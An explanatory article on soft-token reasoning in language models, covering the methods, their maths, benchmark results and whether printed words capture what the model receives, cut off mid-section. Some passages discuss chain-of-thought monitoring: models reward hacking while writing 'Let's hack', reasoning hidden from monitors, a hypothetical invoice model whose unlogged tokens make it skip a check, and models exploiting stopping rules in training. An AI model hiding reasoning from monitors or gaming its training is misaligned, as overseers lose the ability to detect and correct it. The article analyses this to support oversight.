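# Soft-token reasoning: can probability mixtures of word embeddings be read as thoughts?

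## How language models feed words back to themselves, and what soft tokens change

A large language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and adds one of them to the text. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, in ordinary language that people can read. Researchers have also tried latent reasoning, which replaces the written reasoning with vectors (lists of numbers) that pass straight back into the model. Soft tokens fall between these two approaches. A soft token is a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary, and it goes back into the model as a weighted average of the vectors for the individual words. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) call soft tokens concept tokens and describe the resulting reasoning as highly readable, since each token comes with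 a list of words and weights. How much a reader can learn from that list depends on what the model does with the average.

### Once round the loop

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, 50,257 in the case of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that experiments on latent reasoning still use. Each token has an embedding, a vector that serves as the model's input wherever that token occurs. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the vector at every position using information from the positions before it. A vector inside this stack is called a hidden state. The last hidden state at the newest position, h, goes to the output layer, a matrix W with one row per token. Multiplying h by a row gives that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into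 probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) writes the result as softmax(Wh). The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, looks up its embedding and feeds that in as the next input.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "left", "right" and "stop", and uses vectors of two numbers. The rows of its output layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and its embeddings are the same three vectors. If the last hidden state is (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −3, and the probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If the model then samples "left", the next input is (1, 0), the same as it would be if "left" had a probability of 99%.

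Entropy measures the uncertainty that is lost when the model samples one token. For a distribution p, it is H(p) = −Σ p(k) log p(k), summed over all tokens k, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A distribution with everything on one token has an entropy of zero, an even split between two tokens has one bit, and the toy distribution has 0.88 bits. The embedding of "left" contains no information about that uncertainty. In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to ordinary generation because it computes a full distribution at every step but keeps only the sampled token.

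The model carries more than the token from one step to the next. Each layer also draws on earlier positions through an operation called attention, which uses two vectors per position, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later positions draw on that position, and the value is what they receive. The software stores these vectors in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again. No transcript shows the cache, whether the reasoning runs in text or in soft tokens. Anyone who has the model can rebuild the cache from a text transcript by running it through the model again, because the tokens determine everything in the cache. If the reasoning used soft tokens, rebuilding the cache requires the exact soft-token vectors, and a list of the top words is not enough.

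### Why people want to read the working

The cache also has a restriction that explains why written working helps models at all. At later positions, layers 21 and above can use what layer 20 computed at an earlier one, but layer 3 never can. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that in the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by coming out as a token and going in again. A chain of thought, the text a model produces between a question and its answer, therefore works as a kind of memory. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers has to pass through this text at some point. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks Transformers must put some of their reasoning into the text, and that people can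 by default understand it. This is only a default because nothing in the architecture stops tokens from taking on private meanings; training on vast amounts of human language keeps their use ordinary.

Overseers value chains of thought because signs of misbehaviour can appear there before they appear in the model's actions, or even if they never do. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while they exploited flaws in a test or manipulated data. OpenAI already uses automated monitors of this text to catch reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. In the tests behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors given only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors with access to the chain of thought. Monitoring can still miss harmful reasoning that takes place inside the layers while the text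 looks harmless, and it may not keep working. In September 2026 Kahn (2026) reported alarm among safety experts over OpenAI's Astra model, part of which uses recurrent depth, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model produces a token. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Two months later Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in an OpenAI study titled *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, concluded from two proxies they acknowledged were imperfect that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

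### One token, an average, or the hidden state itself

Soft tokens change only the vector that is fed back into the model. In ordinary text generation, that vector is the embedding of one sampled token. A soft token is a weighted sum of token embeddings, with mixture weights that are never negative and sum to one. Soft Thinking samples no token and uses the model's next-token probabilities as the weights, after trimming some unlikely tokens. Mixture of Inputs, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, samples a token as usual and gives it extra weight in the mixture. If the toy model uses its probabilities as weights, its next input is about (0.72, 0.26).

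The convex hull of the embeddings is the set of all their weighted averages, so every soft token lies within it. For the three toy embeddings, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners, including the interior. The soft token (0.72, 0.26) is inside this triangle. The hidden state that produced it, (2, 1), is outside, because its coordinates add up to 3 and those of any weighted average of the three corners add up to at most 1. A real model has many more embeddings and hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but its soft tokens are still confined to the convex hull.

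The average preserves the 27% for "right". Zhang and colleagues speak of a "superposition", a state that holds several candidate continuations at once. The toy vector is a superposition in the sense that both "left" and "right" went into it. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the layers above develop both options or respond to (0.72, 0.26) as they would to a slightly blurred "left". That depends on the trained model, and only experiments can establish it.

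Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), developed by Hao and colleagues at Meta, goes further and bypasses the output layer. One marker shows where latent reasoning begins and another shows where it ends. Between them, the last hidden state directly becomes the next input, so the toy model would receive (2, 1). Only the model's usual final normalisation changes the vector, keeping its numbers from growing too large. In most of their experiments, the researchers fixed the number of these steps in advance, but training a small classifier to end the latent reasoning worked about as well.

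Zhuang and colleagues found that ordinary models could not use hidden states as inputs without retraining. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings. Models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters typically share one table between the embeddings and the output layer, as the toy model does, which helps training align the two kinds of vector. Larger models typically keep separate tables, so the vectors lie in different spaces, and Zhang and colleagues think even extensive retraining struggles to close the gap. A soft token avoids this problem because it is a mixture of embeddings. A milder difficulty remains, because the mixture may be unlike any input in the model's training.

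For Coconut, Hao and colleagues retrained GPT-2 in stages. The model first learned from worked solutions in text. At stage k, hidden-state steps replaced the first k written steps, with one hidden-state step per written step in logic problems and two in arithmetic. The training objective scored only the remaining text, so it trained the hidden states to help predict that text, not to resemble the sentences they replaced. Human reasoning still shaped the process, since the curriculum started from human-readable solutions, and a version trained without the curriculum did no better than a model that answered immediately. But Hao and colleagues write that "the latent thought is not intended to be mapped back to language space".

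Researchers can still try to map a hidden state back to tokens. The logit lens applies the output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the computation, to see which tokens that state favours. Suppose the toy model's hidden state halfway up the stack is (0, 1). The lens gives scores of 0, 1 and −1, so "right" leads with 67%, even though "left" leads at the top of the stack. With Coconut, researchers apply the same lens to the hidden states that are fed back into the model. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) give the example of a question asking how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top token was "30" at one latent step, "40" at a later one and "70" at the last. At the steps in between, the top tokens were formatting symbols.

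The lens returns a ranked list of tokens for any vector, even one far outside the convex hull, so the crossword example may be a legible calculation, but its readable output doesn't establish that. For a Coconut state, the percentages describe how the vector compares with the rows of the output layer. For a soft token, they are the weights used to build the input, so someone with the full list and the embedding table can reconstruct it exactly. This is the best argument for calling soft tokens readable, but it holds only for the full list. A top-1 transcript, which records only the highest-weighted token at each step, looks like a chain of thought but doesn't guarantee that the inputs can be reconstructed.

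### Three questions about readability

"Readable" can mean three things: that a person can print the state as words, that those words predict what the model does next, or that whatever the words leave out has no effect on the model's behaviour. Soft tokens are readable in the first sense by construction. Whether they are readable in the other two senses is an empirical question, and showing that one holds does not show that the other does.

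In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score ordinary chains of thought on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's output. They distinguish both from faithfulness, the match between the text and the model's actual internal process, which they think current tools cannot measure directly. To check their scoring, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Deleting paragraphs or key steps lowered the coverage score but often left legibility intact, so a text can be easy to follow even when its most important step is missing. On hard problems that the models had solved, the written reasoning of five models averaged above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Any replacement for text should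 be compared with these high scores.

Coverage measures whether a person could get from the text to the answer, but the model may have relied on something else. To find out whether an omitted part matters, researchers have to hold the printed part fixed, change the rest, and see whether the model behaves differently. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar test for text, in which researchers alter a chain of thought and check whether the final answer changes. If changing the omitted part has no effect, the omission may be harmless, or the model may not be using the state at all, in which case the printed words have no effect either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore test whether a model needs its latent steps before trying to decode them.

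The most heavily weighted words in a soft token can predict a model's decision and still leave out information that affects its behaviour. Suppose a company's model reviews invoices and reasons in soft tokens. At one step the mixture puts 90% of its weight on "approve" and 7% on "accept", with the remaining 3%, the tail of the distribution, spread over thousands of other tokens. The log keeps only the top two words, and they correctly predict that the model will approve the invoice. But the model has learned in training to skip its check of the bank details only when the tail gives extra weight to tokens that resemble one particular supplier's name. An engineer could take one invoice where the model skipped the check and one where it didn't, then swap their tails while keeping the top two weights fixed. The model would now run the check on the first invoice and skip it on the second, but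 the log would show the same two words for both.

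## How a soft token is built: Soft Thinking, Mixture of Inputs and selective variants

In the invoice example, the tail could steer the model only because the mixture included it. Methods for building soft tokens differ in how much of the tail they include and how much weight they give to the word that appears in the log. Soft Thinking and Mixture of Inputs, both published in May 2025, are near opposite ends of that range. Neither changes the model's parameters, so anyone with an open-weight model can try them.

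### Soft Thinking

Zhang and colleagues' software trims the next-token distribution before mixing embeddings. The model computes its probabilities at a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability towards the leading tokens. The software keeps the 30 most probable tokens, narrows these to the smallest leading group that holds at least 95% of the probability, and then keeps only the top n tokens of that group. The best value of n was 15 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and 10 for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, averages the embeddings with these weights and feeds the result back as the next input.

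Suppose the model gives 50% to "first", 25% to "multiply", 15% to "break" and 6% to "start", and splits the other 4% among thousands of other tokens. Soft Thinking's filter keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches 95%, so it keeps these four, which total 96%, and drops the rest. Dividing by 0.96 gives mixture weights of about 52%, 26%, 16% and 6%. If "first" alone had 95% or more, the filter would keep nothing else, and the soft token would be the ordinary embedding of "first".

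The loop ends when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the most probable token, and the model then samples its answer as ordinary text. The reasoning involves no sampling, so repeated runs on the same question produce the same soft tokens. The readable log that Zhang and colleagues show is a top-1 transcript, which lists the most probable token at each step.

Mixtures are unfamiliar inputs for these models, and after many of them the models tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule called Cold Stop, which counts consecutive steps where the entropy of the distribution is below a threshold τ. When the count reaches a set run length, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and the model has to answer. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and run lengths from 128 to 1,024 steps. With two candidate tokens and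 natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.2 means that the leading token has about 95% of the probability, and 0.01 means about 99.9%.

The rule can catch repetition because a model stuck in a loop is usually almost certain of each next token. It can also stop a model that is justifiably confident, which saves tokens if the answer is already settled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Cold Stop doesn't solve the underlying problem and suggest training models on soft tokens instead. But in *Multiplex Thinking* (2026), a study of a related method that uses reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit low-entropy stopping rules during training, which made training unstable and the output incoherent. That method stops only when the end-of-reasoning marker is the most probable token.

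### Does an average of words add up all the paths?

Zhang and colleagues justify the averaging as a cheap approximation to a very large sum. A model could reach an answer y to a question x through many different chains of thought t₁, t₂, …, tₘ. The overall probability of the answer adds up all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(t₁ | x) Σ p(t₂ | x, t₁) … Σ p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁) p(y | x, t₁, …, tₘ)

Each Σ runs over the whole vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, even ten-token chains give more than 10⁵¹ paths, so nobody can compute the sum directly.

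The shortcut begins with the outermost sum. Write each possible first token as a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The average of these vectors, weighted by probability, is the distribution itself, which Zhang and colleagues call ct₁. They then make the approximation

Σ p(t₁ | x) p(y | x, t₁) ≈ p(y | x, ct₁)

The left side averages the model's results over every possible first token, while the right side runs the model once on the average of the tokens' embeddings. Repeating this step for t₂, t₃ and so on replaces the whole sum with a single sequence of soft tokens.

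The two sides always agree only if the result is linear in the input, so that an input halfway between two tokens gives a result halfway between theirs. Transformer layers are not linear. Suppose the probability that a model finally answers "yes" follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))), where s is the share of "left" in one input. Pure "left" gives 99.3% and pure "right" gives 0.7%. If the model would choose "left" 73% of the time, the true sum, which weights these two results by how often each token is chosen, is about 73%. A soft token with 73% "left" gives 91%. A steeper curve would bring this figure closer to 100%, leaving "right" with almost no influence.

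Even a model that responded linearly to each soft token separately could get the average over whole paths wrong. For example, a maze might have two ways out, "left, up" and "right, down", which the model takes equally often. Every path it samples leads out, so the probability of escape is 100%. In soft tokens, the first step is half "left" and half "right", and the second is half "up" and half "down", which loses the information that "up" belongs with "left". A model that is linear in each input would average over all four combinations, two of which end at a wall, and would estimate the probability of escape at 50%.

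The path-sum argument gives a reason to expect that an average might preserve several options, but it can't account for a gain in accuracy on a single attempt. Sampling one chain of thought and then one answer already produces each answer y with probability p(y | x). If soft tokens computed the sum perfectly and the model then sampled its answer, it would be right just as often. A perfect sum would raise accuracy only if the model then chose the most probable answer, which is roughly what majority voting over many chains does.

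### The accuracy results, with and without Cold Stop

Zhang and colleagues reported that Soft Thinking improved accuracy. They tested QwQ-32B and two DeepSeek models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on four maths and science benchmarks, and measured pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. QwQ-32B improved the most, by 2.48 points, from an average of 83.84% with ordinary sampling to 86.32% with Soft Thinking. The DeepSeek models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. On three programming benchmarks, the gains were between 0.48 and 0.90 points. Soft Thinking also shortened outputs by 11.6% to 22.4%, counting only the problems that each method solved.

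About two thirds of the 2.48 points came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Soft Thinking solved 25 of them, and ordinary sampling averaged about 23 over 16 attempts. The researchers tried four entropy thresholds and four run lengths and reported the best combination, which favours the method they were tuning. The gains could be real, but they are small compared with these sources of error.

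Much of the benefit also depended on Cold Stop. Without it, QwQ-32B with soft tokens scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 76.9% and 62.0% for ordinary sampling. With Cold Stop, the soft-token scores rose to 83.3% and 62.7%. Zhang and colleagues did not test ordinary sampling with Cold Stop, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the mixtures and how much from Cold Stop.

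In another test, they gave the top five tokens equal weights instead of using the probabilities, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 6.7%. Each mixture contained nearly the same tokens, but in different proportions. The damage probably came mostly from steps where one token had nearly all the probability, because equal weights would give four fifths of the input to tokens with almost none. Knowing what went into the model therefore requires the weights as well as the tokens.

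### Mixture of Inputs

Zhuang and colleagues leave the printed text alone and change only the next input. They use Bayesian statistics to choose the mixture weights, starting with a prior belief based on the next-token distribution p and updating it after observing the token that the model sampled.

For the prior they use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. Its parameters work like counts of earlier observations. Mixture of Inputs gives token i a count of H·pᵢ. Here H is the normalised entropy, the entropy of p divided by log V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when every token is equally likely. The sampled token then receives an extra count of β + 1 − H, where β is a number that the user sets. All the counts add up to β + 1, and dividing by this total gives the mixture weights:

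wᵢ = (H·pᵢ + (β + 1 − H)·yᵢ) / (β + 1)

The value of yᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. If the sampled token had probability q, the other tokens together receive H(1 − q)/(β + 1).

A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens might give three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.898 nats and log V is 11.92, so H is about 0.075. If β is 1 and the model samples the second word, that word's weight is (0.075 × 0.3 + 1.925)/2, or about 97%. The first word, which had twice the probability, gets about 2%, and the third gets 0.4%. Soft Thinking would have given the three words weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

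The weights are so lopsided because log V is large. When the probability is split among a few words, the entropy is low compared with that of an even spread over 150,000 tokens. With β = 1, the sampled word would get 91% of the weight even if ten words were equally likely, and its weight can never fall below half, however high the entropy is.

A transcript from Mixture of Inputs therefore leaves out only a few percent of the input's weight at an uncertain step and almost nothing at a confident one. Zhuang and colleagues tested the method with four models on AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench and Countdown, a puzzle about combining four given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 model-task pairs and fell by 0.23 points in the other, for a mean gain of 1.8 points. If the mixing caused these gains, then the small part of the input missing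 from the transcript does affect the reasoning.

Some of the gain may come from tuning. On AIME and Countdown, the researchers tried 72 combinations of settings for Mixture of Inputs and 12 for ordinary sampling, then compared the best of each. The mean gain on those two tasks was 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, where they fixed the settings in advance. Mixture of Inputs also did best on Countdown with β above 1, which makes the mixture even more like a single word. With β = 4, the sampled word in the example would get 99% of the weight. The remaining 1% probably has little effect, although these tests can't rule it out.

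The clearest evidence that large mixtures can do harm comes from Direct Mixture, a comparison in which Zhuang and colleagues ignored the sampled token and used the probabilities as the weights, without Cold Stop. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary sampling in 12 of the 16 pairs. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 76.3% to 53.4% for QwQ-32B and from 54.0% to 23.9% for DAPO-Qwen-32B. However, Google's Gemma-3-27B did slightly better on average with Direct Mixture than with ordinary sampling.

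One likely reason for the collapse on programming tasks is that Mixture of Inputs works on every token a model generates, including the answer. With Direct Mixture, a model can print one variable name while its next input is mostly another, so the printed program comes to differ from the one the model has been processing. Soft Thinking avoids this by returning to ordinary tokens for the answer. But QwQ-32B also lost accuracy on programming with Soft Thinking when Cold Stop was off, so mixing tokens in the answer probably doesn't fully explain the collapse.

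### Soft tokens at some steps only

Most steps in a chain of thought involve little choice. Once a model has written "43 multiplied", the next word is almost certainly "by", so a mixture can only add noise. Several teams have therefore built methods that switch between soft tokens and ordinary text.

*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between blocks of soft tokens and blocks of ordinary text. The model starts with soft tokens and changes to text as soon as the entropy drops below its value at the first step of the block. It stays in text for at least 512 steps, then returns to soft tokens if the entropy has risen above its value at the start of the text block. The minimum gives the model time to develop one line of reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, removing it made the model switch back and forth, and accuracy on two maths benchmarks fell from 91.9% to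 89.1%.

Each time SwiReasoning returns to text, it also blends the embedding of the end-of-reasoning marker into the input, at first with 30% of the weight, to nudge the model towards an answer. This share does not come from the model's distribution, so a list of the model's most probable words would not show it. When Shi and colleagues raised the marker's starting share from 70% to 80%, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 fell from 45% to 14%.

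*SeLaR* (Fu and Luo, 2026) decides at every step whether to feed the model a single token or a mixture. It takes the three most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and computes the entropy, divided by log 3 so that an even three-way split scores 1. If the result is at or below a threshold, the model gets the embedding of its sampled token. Above the threshold, it gets a mixture of the three embeddings, shifted away from that of the most probable token. Fu and Luo add this shift because they think the model would otherwise follow that token and drop the alternatives. If e is the mixture, e₁ the embedding of the most probable token and H₃ the rescaled entropy, the new input is e + H₃(e − e₁). In tests on Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 83.6% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for ordinary sampling and 75.7% for the method without the shift.

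*CoTS* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) blends the sampled token's embedding with a soft token, without using a threshold. The soft token's share is p₂/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. This share approaches zero when one token dominates and reaches one half when the top two are equally likely, so the sampled token always keeps at least half of the weight. On Qwen3.5-9B, the soft token's share averaged only 4.2%.

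These three methods are based on the assumption that mixtures help most when the model is unsure. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *ThinkRouter*. They found that chains of soft tokens ending in wrong answers usually contained fewer low-confidence steps than chains ending in right ones. They attribute this to noise from averaging incompatible options, which can build up until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported answer. ThinkRouter therefore samples an ordinary token when the highest probability is below a threshold and uses a soft token when it is above. On maths and science benchmarks it beat Soft Thinking by 5.6 to 13.8 points on average, depending on the model. But in most cases a control that picked between soft and ordinary tokens at random also beat Soft Thinking, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer soft tokens, wherever they are.

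Comparisons between the methods are just as unsettled. The table shows the difference in average accuracy from ordinary sampling, in percentage points. The averages cover five benchmarks in the first two rows and six in the others.

| Test | Soft Thinking | SwiReasoning | SeLaR | CoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | −1.5 | +2.0 | – | – |
| Fu and Luo, Qwen3-8B | −2.7 | −3.3 | +3.9 | – |
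| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | +1.8 | +0.2 | −11.1 | +5.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B | −11.6 | +1.2 | −4.7 | +4.9 |

Each team's own method came first in its own tests, and SeLaR went from best to worst when another team ran it on a different model. Soft Thinking scored below ordinary sampling in three of the four rows. The AIME sets, with only 30 problems each, make up two of the five benchmarks in one average and three of the six in another, so a handful of problems can noticeably change the result. Fu and Luo also used whichever threshold scored best on each benchmark. With a single threshold of 0.5, their gain over sampling shrank from 3.9 points to 1.2. These results are too unstable to show that mixing at uncertain steps improves reasoning.

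They are more informative about how much of the reasoning stays in ordinary text. With SeLaR, soft steps made up 6.2% to 13.8% of the tokens on Qwen3-8B, depending on the benchmark, and 8.8% to 15.3% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Roughly 85% to 94% of the trace was therefore ordinary text, in which the printed token was exactly what the model received. SwiReasoning's switching rule suggests that its traces are mostly text too, because soft tokens could fill half of a long trace only if a typical soft block lasted about 512 steps without the entropy ever dropping below its starting value.

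At the remaining steps, probability is spread over several words, and the printed word can be a poor guide to the input. SeLaR still samples and prints one token at these steps, but the model receives the mixture. The next table uses the earlier example of three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to show how much of the next input the printed word accounts for. Soft Thinking doesn't sample, so its log always shows the most probable word.

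| Method | Model samples the first word | Model samples the second word |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Inputs (β = 1) | 98% | 97% |
| CoTS | 87% | 77% |
| Soft Thinking | 60% | 60% |
| SeLaR | 27% | 55% |

SeLaR's push takes so much weight from the leading word that the second word ends up with the most. The push goes further when the probabilities are closer together. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the leading word's weight becomes −19%, so the input is no longer a weighted average of the three words. The log would still most often show the leading word at that step.

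## Reading a soft token as words, and what the printed words leave out

The software that builds a soft token already has every token and weight that goes into it, so developers can print them all, rather than just one word per step, without any decoding. But a full printout of one solution can run to tens of thousands of weighted words, so in practice people read something shorter.

### Transcripts, tables and entropy traces

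The shortest readout is the top-1 transcript, in which neighbouring words can come from different lines of reasoning. The maze has two ways out, "left, up" and "right, down". If "left" has 51% of the weight at the first step and "down" has 51% at the second, the transcript is "left, down", a route that ends at a wall and that the model would never write in ordinary text.

A table of the heaviest tokens and their weights can reveal such a split. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) printed every token with more than 1% of the weight for a small DeepSeek model they had trained with soft tokens. At one step of a school maths problem, the two heaviest tokens were "No" and "Yeah". A top-1 transcript would have shown only the heavier one.

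Zheng and colleagues think the model was keeping several branches of reasoning open. That is possible, but the soft token may only reflect uncertainty about how to begin the next sentence. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) similarly argues that a blend of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about syntax, not two ways of solving the problem. Exploring real alternatives in parallel would probably mean mixing whole strategies, which single tokens can't represent.

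An entropy trace reduces each step to one number. An even split between "No" and "Yeah" has the same entropy as an even split between "(" and "{", so the trace can't distinguish uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about brackets. But if the entropy is H bits, the leading token must have a probability of at least 2^(−H), which is 87% at 0.2 bits and 50% at 1 bit. A reader can use the trace to find the steps where the top-1 transcript might leave out a lot, then look those steps up in the table.

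### The evidence for "highly readable"

Zhang and colleagues support their claim of readability with one worked example, the multiplication 43 × 34. They print the top-1 transcript of Soft Thinking next to an ordinary chain of thought. The transcript splits 34 into 30 and 4, multiplies 43 by 4 to get 172 and by 30 to get 1,290, and adds the two to get 1,462. It takes 96 tokens, compared with 157 for the ordinary chain, and is just as easy to follow.

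A second figure shows the three tokens with the most weight at each step. The weight was spread more evenly where the model was choosing its wording or approach, such as in the first three steps, and was nearly all on one token during the arithmetic. At steps 36 and 37, the weight was split between multiplying by 4 and by 30, with more on 4. At step 42, the model multiplied by 4. Zhang and colleagues present this as the model exploring several paths across consecutive soft tokens.

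The example shows that a top-1 transcript can be coherent, but not how often it is. The researchers picked the problem, and they did not score a larger set of transcripts or ask people to predict the model's behaviour from them. Emmons and colleagues' measures of legibility and coverage would suit such scoring. The length comparison also uses only one output of each kind, and another sample of ordinary text might have been shorter.

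The split between 4 and 30 is weaker evidence of exploration than it looks, because either order gives the same total and the model was choosing between two ways of arranging one calculation. During the arithmetic itself, the soft tokens were almost ordinary tokens, so a transcript of the top words was bound to be accurate. We can learn little from this example about harder problems, where a model may stay undecided between approaches that lead to different answers.

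### Directions and positions

Combinations of word embeddings can point in almost any direction, which leaves a soft token almost no other direction in which to hide information. QwQ-32B has about 150,000 tokens, and each embedding consists of 5,120 numbers. If 5,120 of the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then adding and subtracting multiples of them can produce any vector, including every hidden state. This condition generally holds when there are so many more tokens than dimensions.

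A soft token's weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The toy model's hidden state (2, 1), which lies outside the convex hull, can be written with weights that meet either condition but not both. It equals two times "left" (1, 0) plus one times "right" (0, 1), but those weights sum to 3. It also equals 4/3 of "left" plus 1/3 of "right" minus 2/3 of "stop" (−1, −1), where the weights sum to one but one is negative.

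In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) define a latent token as any vector in the linear span of the embeddings, meaning any weighted sum of them, with negative weights allowed. They want to keep latent tokens close to the model's vocabulary and exclude raw hidden states, but if the embeddings span the whole space, the definition admits every hidden state. The restriction in their training method, Latent-SFT, comes instead from a softmax that turns each state into non-negative weights summing to one.

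### One vector, many lists of words

Averaging turns about 150,000 weights into 5,120 numbers, so it must lose information. The weights sum to one, so all but one of them can vary freely. Holding the average fixed removes 5,120 of those degrees of freedom, which leaves roughly 144,900 independent ways to change the weights without changing the vector.

Suppose the toy model gains a fourth token, "wait", with the embedding (0, 0). An even three-way split between "left", "right" and "stop" averages to (0, 0), and so does a mixture with all its weight on "wait". The first mixture has an entropy of 1.58 bits and the second has zero, but the layers above receive the same input. Zheng and colleagues point out that, in general, infinitely many distributions can produce the same soft token. The softmax gives every token at least a little probability, so you can always move some from one group of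 tokens to another without changing the weighted average.

A list of words is therefore only one of many correct descriptions of an untrimmed soft token. Someone who has the vector but no log can't tell which list produced it.

Two different mixtures of only a few tokens, by contrast, are very unlikely to give the same vector. If two mixtures of 15 tokens did, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 30 embeddings, with weights summing to zero, that cancelled out exactly. In 5,120 dimensions, 30 vectors almost never cancel like this unless something special relates them, just as three points placed at random in a room almost never fall on one line. The same argument works for mixtures of up to 2,560 tokens. Real embeddings are not random, and two tokens with identical embeddings would be interchangeable, but apart from such cases, only one list of 15 tokens and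 their weights can produce a given 15-token mixture.

Soft Thinking trims its mixtures to 15 tokens or fewer, so a log of those tokens and their exact weights is a complete record of the input. Zheng and colleagues rely on this in their training software, which stores the weights of up to five tokens at each step and later rebuilds the soft tokens from them. It has to store the final weights because the method adds random noise to the model's probabilities before mixing. An earlier method added the noise to the averaged vector instead. The result almost certainly didn't match any mixture of a few tokens, so the software had to pass on the whole vector.

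A complete record can still be impossible to understand. With Soft Thinking, QwQ-32B's correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,627 tokens. With up to 15 entries per step, a full log of a solution that long could contain nearly 160,000 weighted words, many of them spelling variants or fragments.

Even the leading words may make no sense. Deng and colleagues give an example in which a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses seven and sells the other nine for $2 each. A model trained with Latent-SFT produced top-1 tokens that formed a string of digits and symbols, including "47", "000" and "9218", and then correctly answered 18. Deng and colleagues describe the tokens as unintelligible to people. A reader can pick 9, 2 and 18 out of "9218", but it's easy to find a calculation in a string of digits when you already know the solution.

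### A flat cloud of embeddings

Embeddings spread much further in some directions than in others, which a count of dimensions doesn't show. Singular values measure this spread. Deng and colleagues plotted the singular values of several language models' embedding matrices and found a steep drop, with a small share of the directions accounting for most of the spread. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially, was well below the number of dimensions.

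*Chaos in reason* (2026) reached a similar result with a different measure, the correlation dimension, which tracks how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. A vocabulary of about 150,000 embeddings had a much lower correlation dimension than random vectors with the same number of coordinates.

A low effective rank makes the limits on a soft token's weights more restrictive. Suppose the embeddings extend one unit either side of zero in one direction and only 0.01 in another. Signed combinations can reach a point one unit out in the narrow direction, but only if the absolute values of their weights add up to at least 100. A soft token's weights add up to one, so it can't go beyond 0.01 in that direction, and the convex hull is flat. Different mixtures can also lie very close together, so the words are harder to recover from a rounded copy of the vector. The log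 avoids this problem because it records the words directly.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the space in which models represent meaning is low-dimensional. Singular values alone can't establish that, because they measure how far embeddings spread in each direction, not how much the model uses that direction, and a layer can greatly amplify a small difference.

Low correlation dimension may also affect where soft tokens lie. If embeddings lie on or near a curved surface, their averages will mostly lie off it, just as the midpoint of two places on a globe is inside the globe. A soft token can then be inside the convex hull but far from every word, which may partly explain why mixtures are unfamiliar to models.

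### What the tail can contain

A short table leaves out the tail of the distribution. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that the full distribution can encode everything in the last hidden state. The proof uses logarithms to undo the softmax. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, and each score is a linear function of the hidden state.

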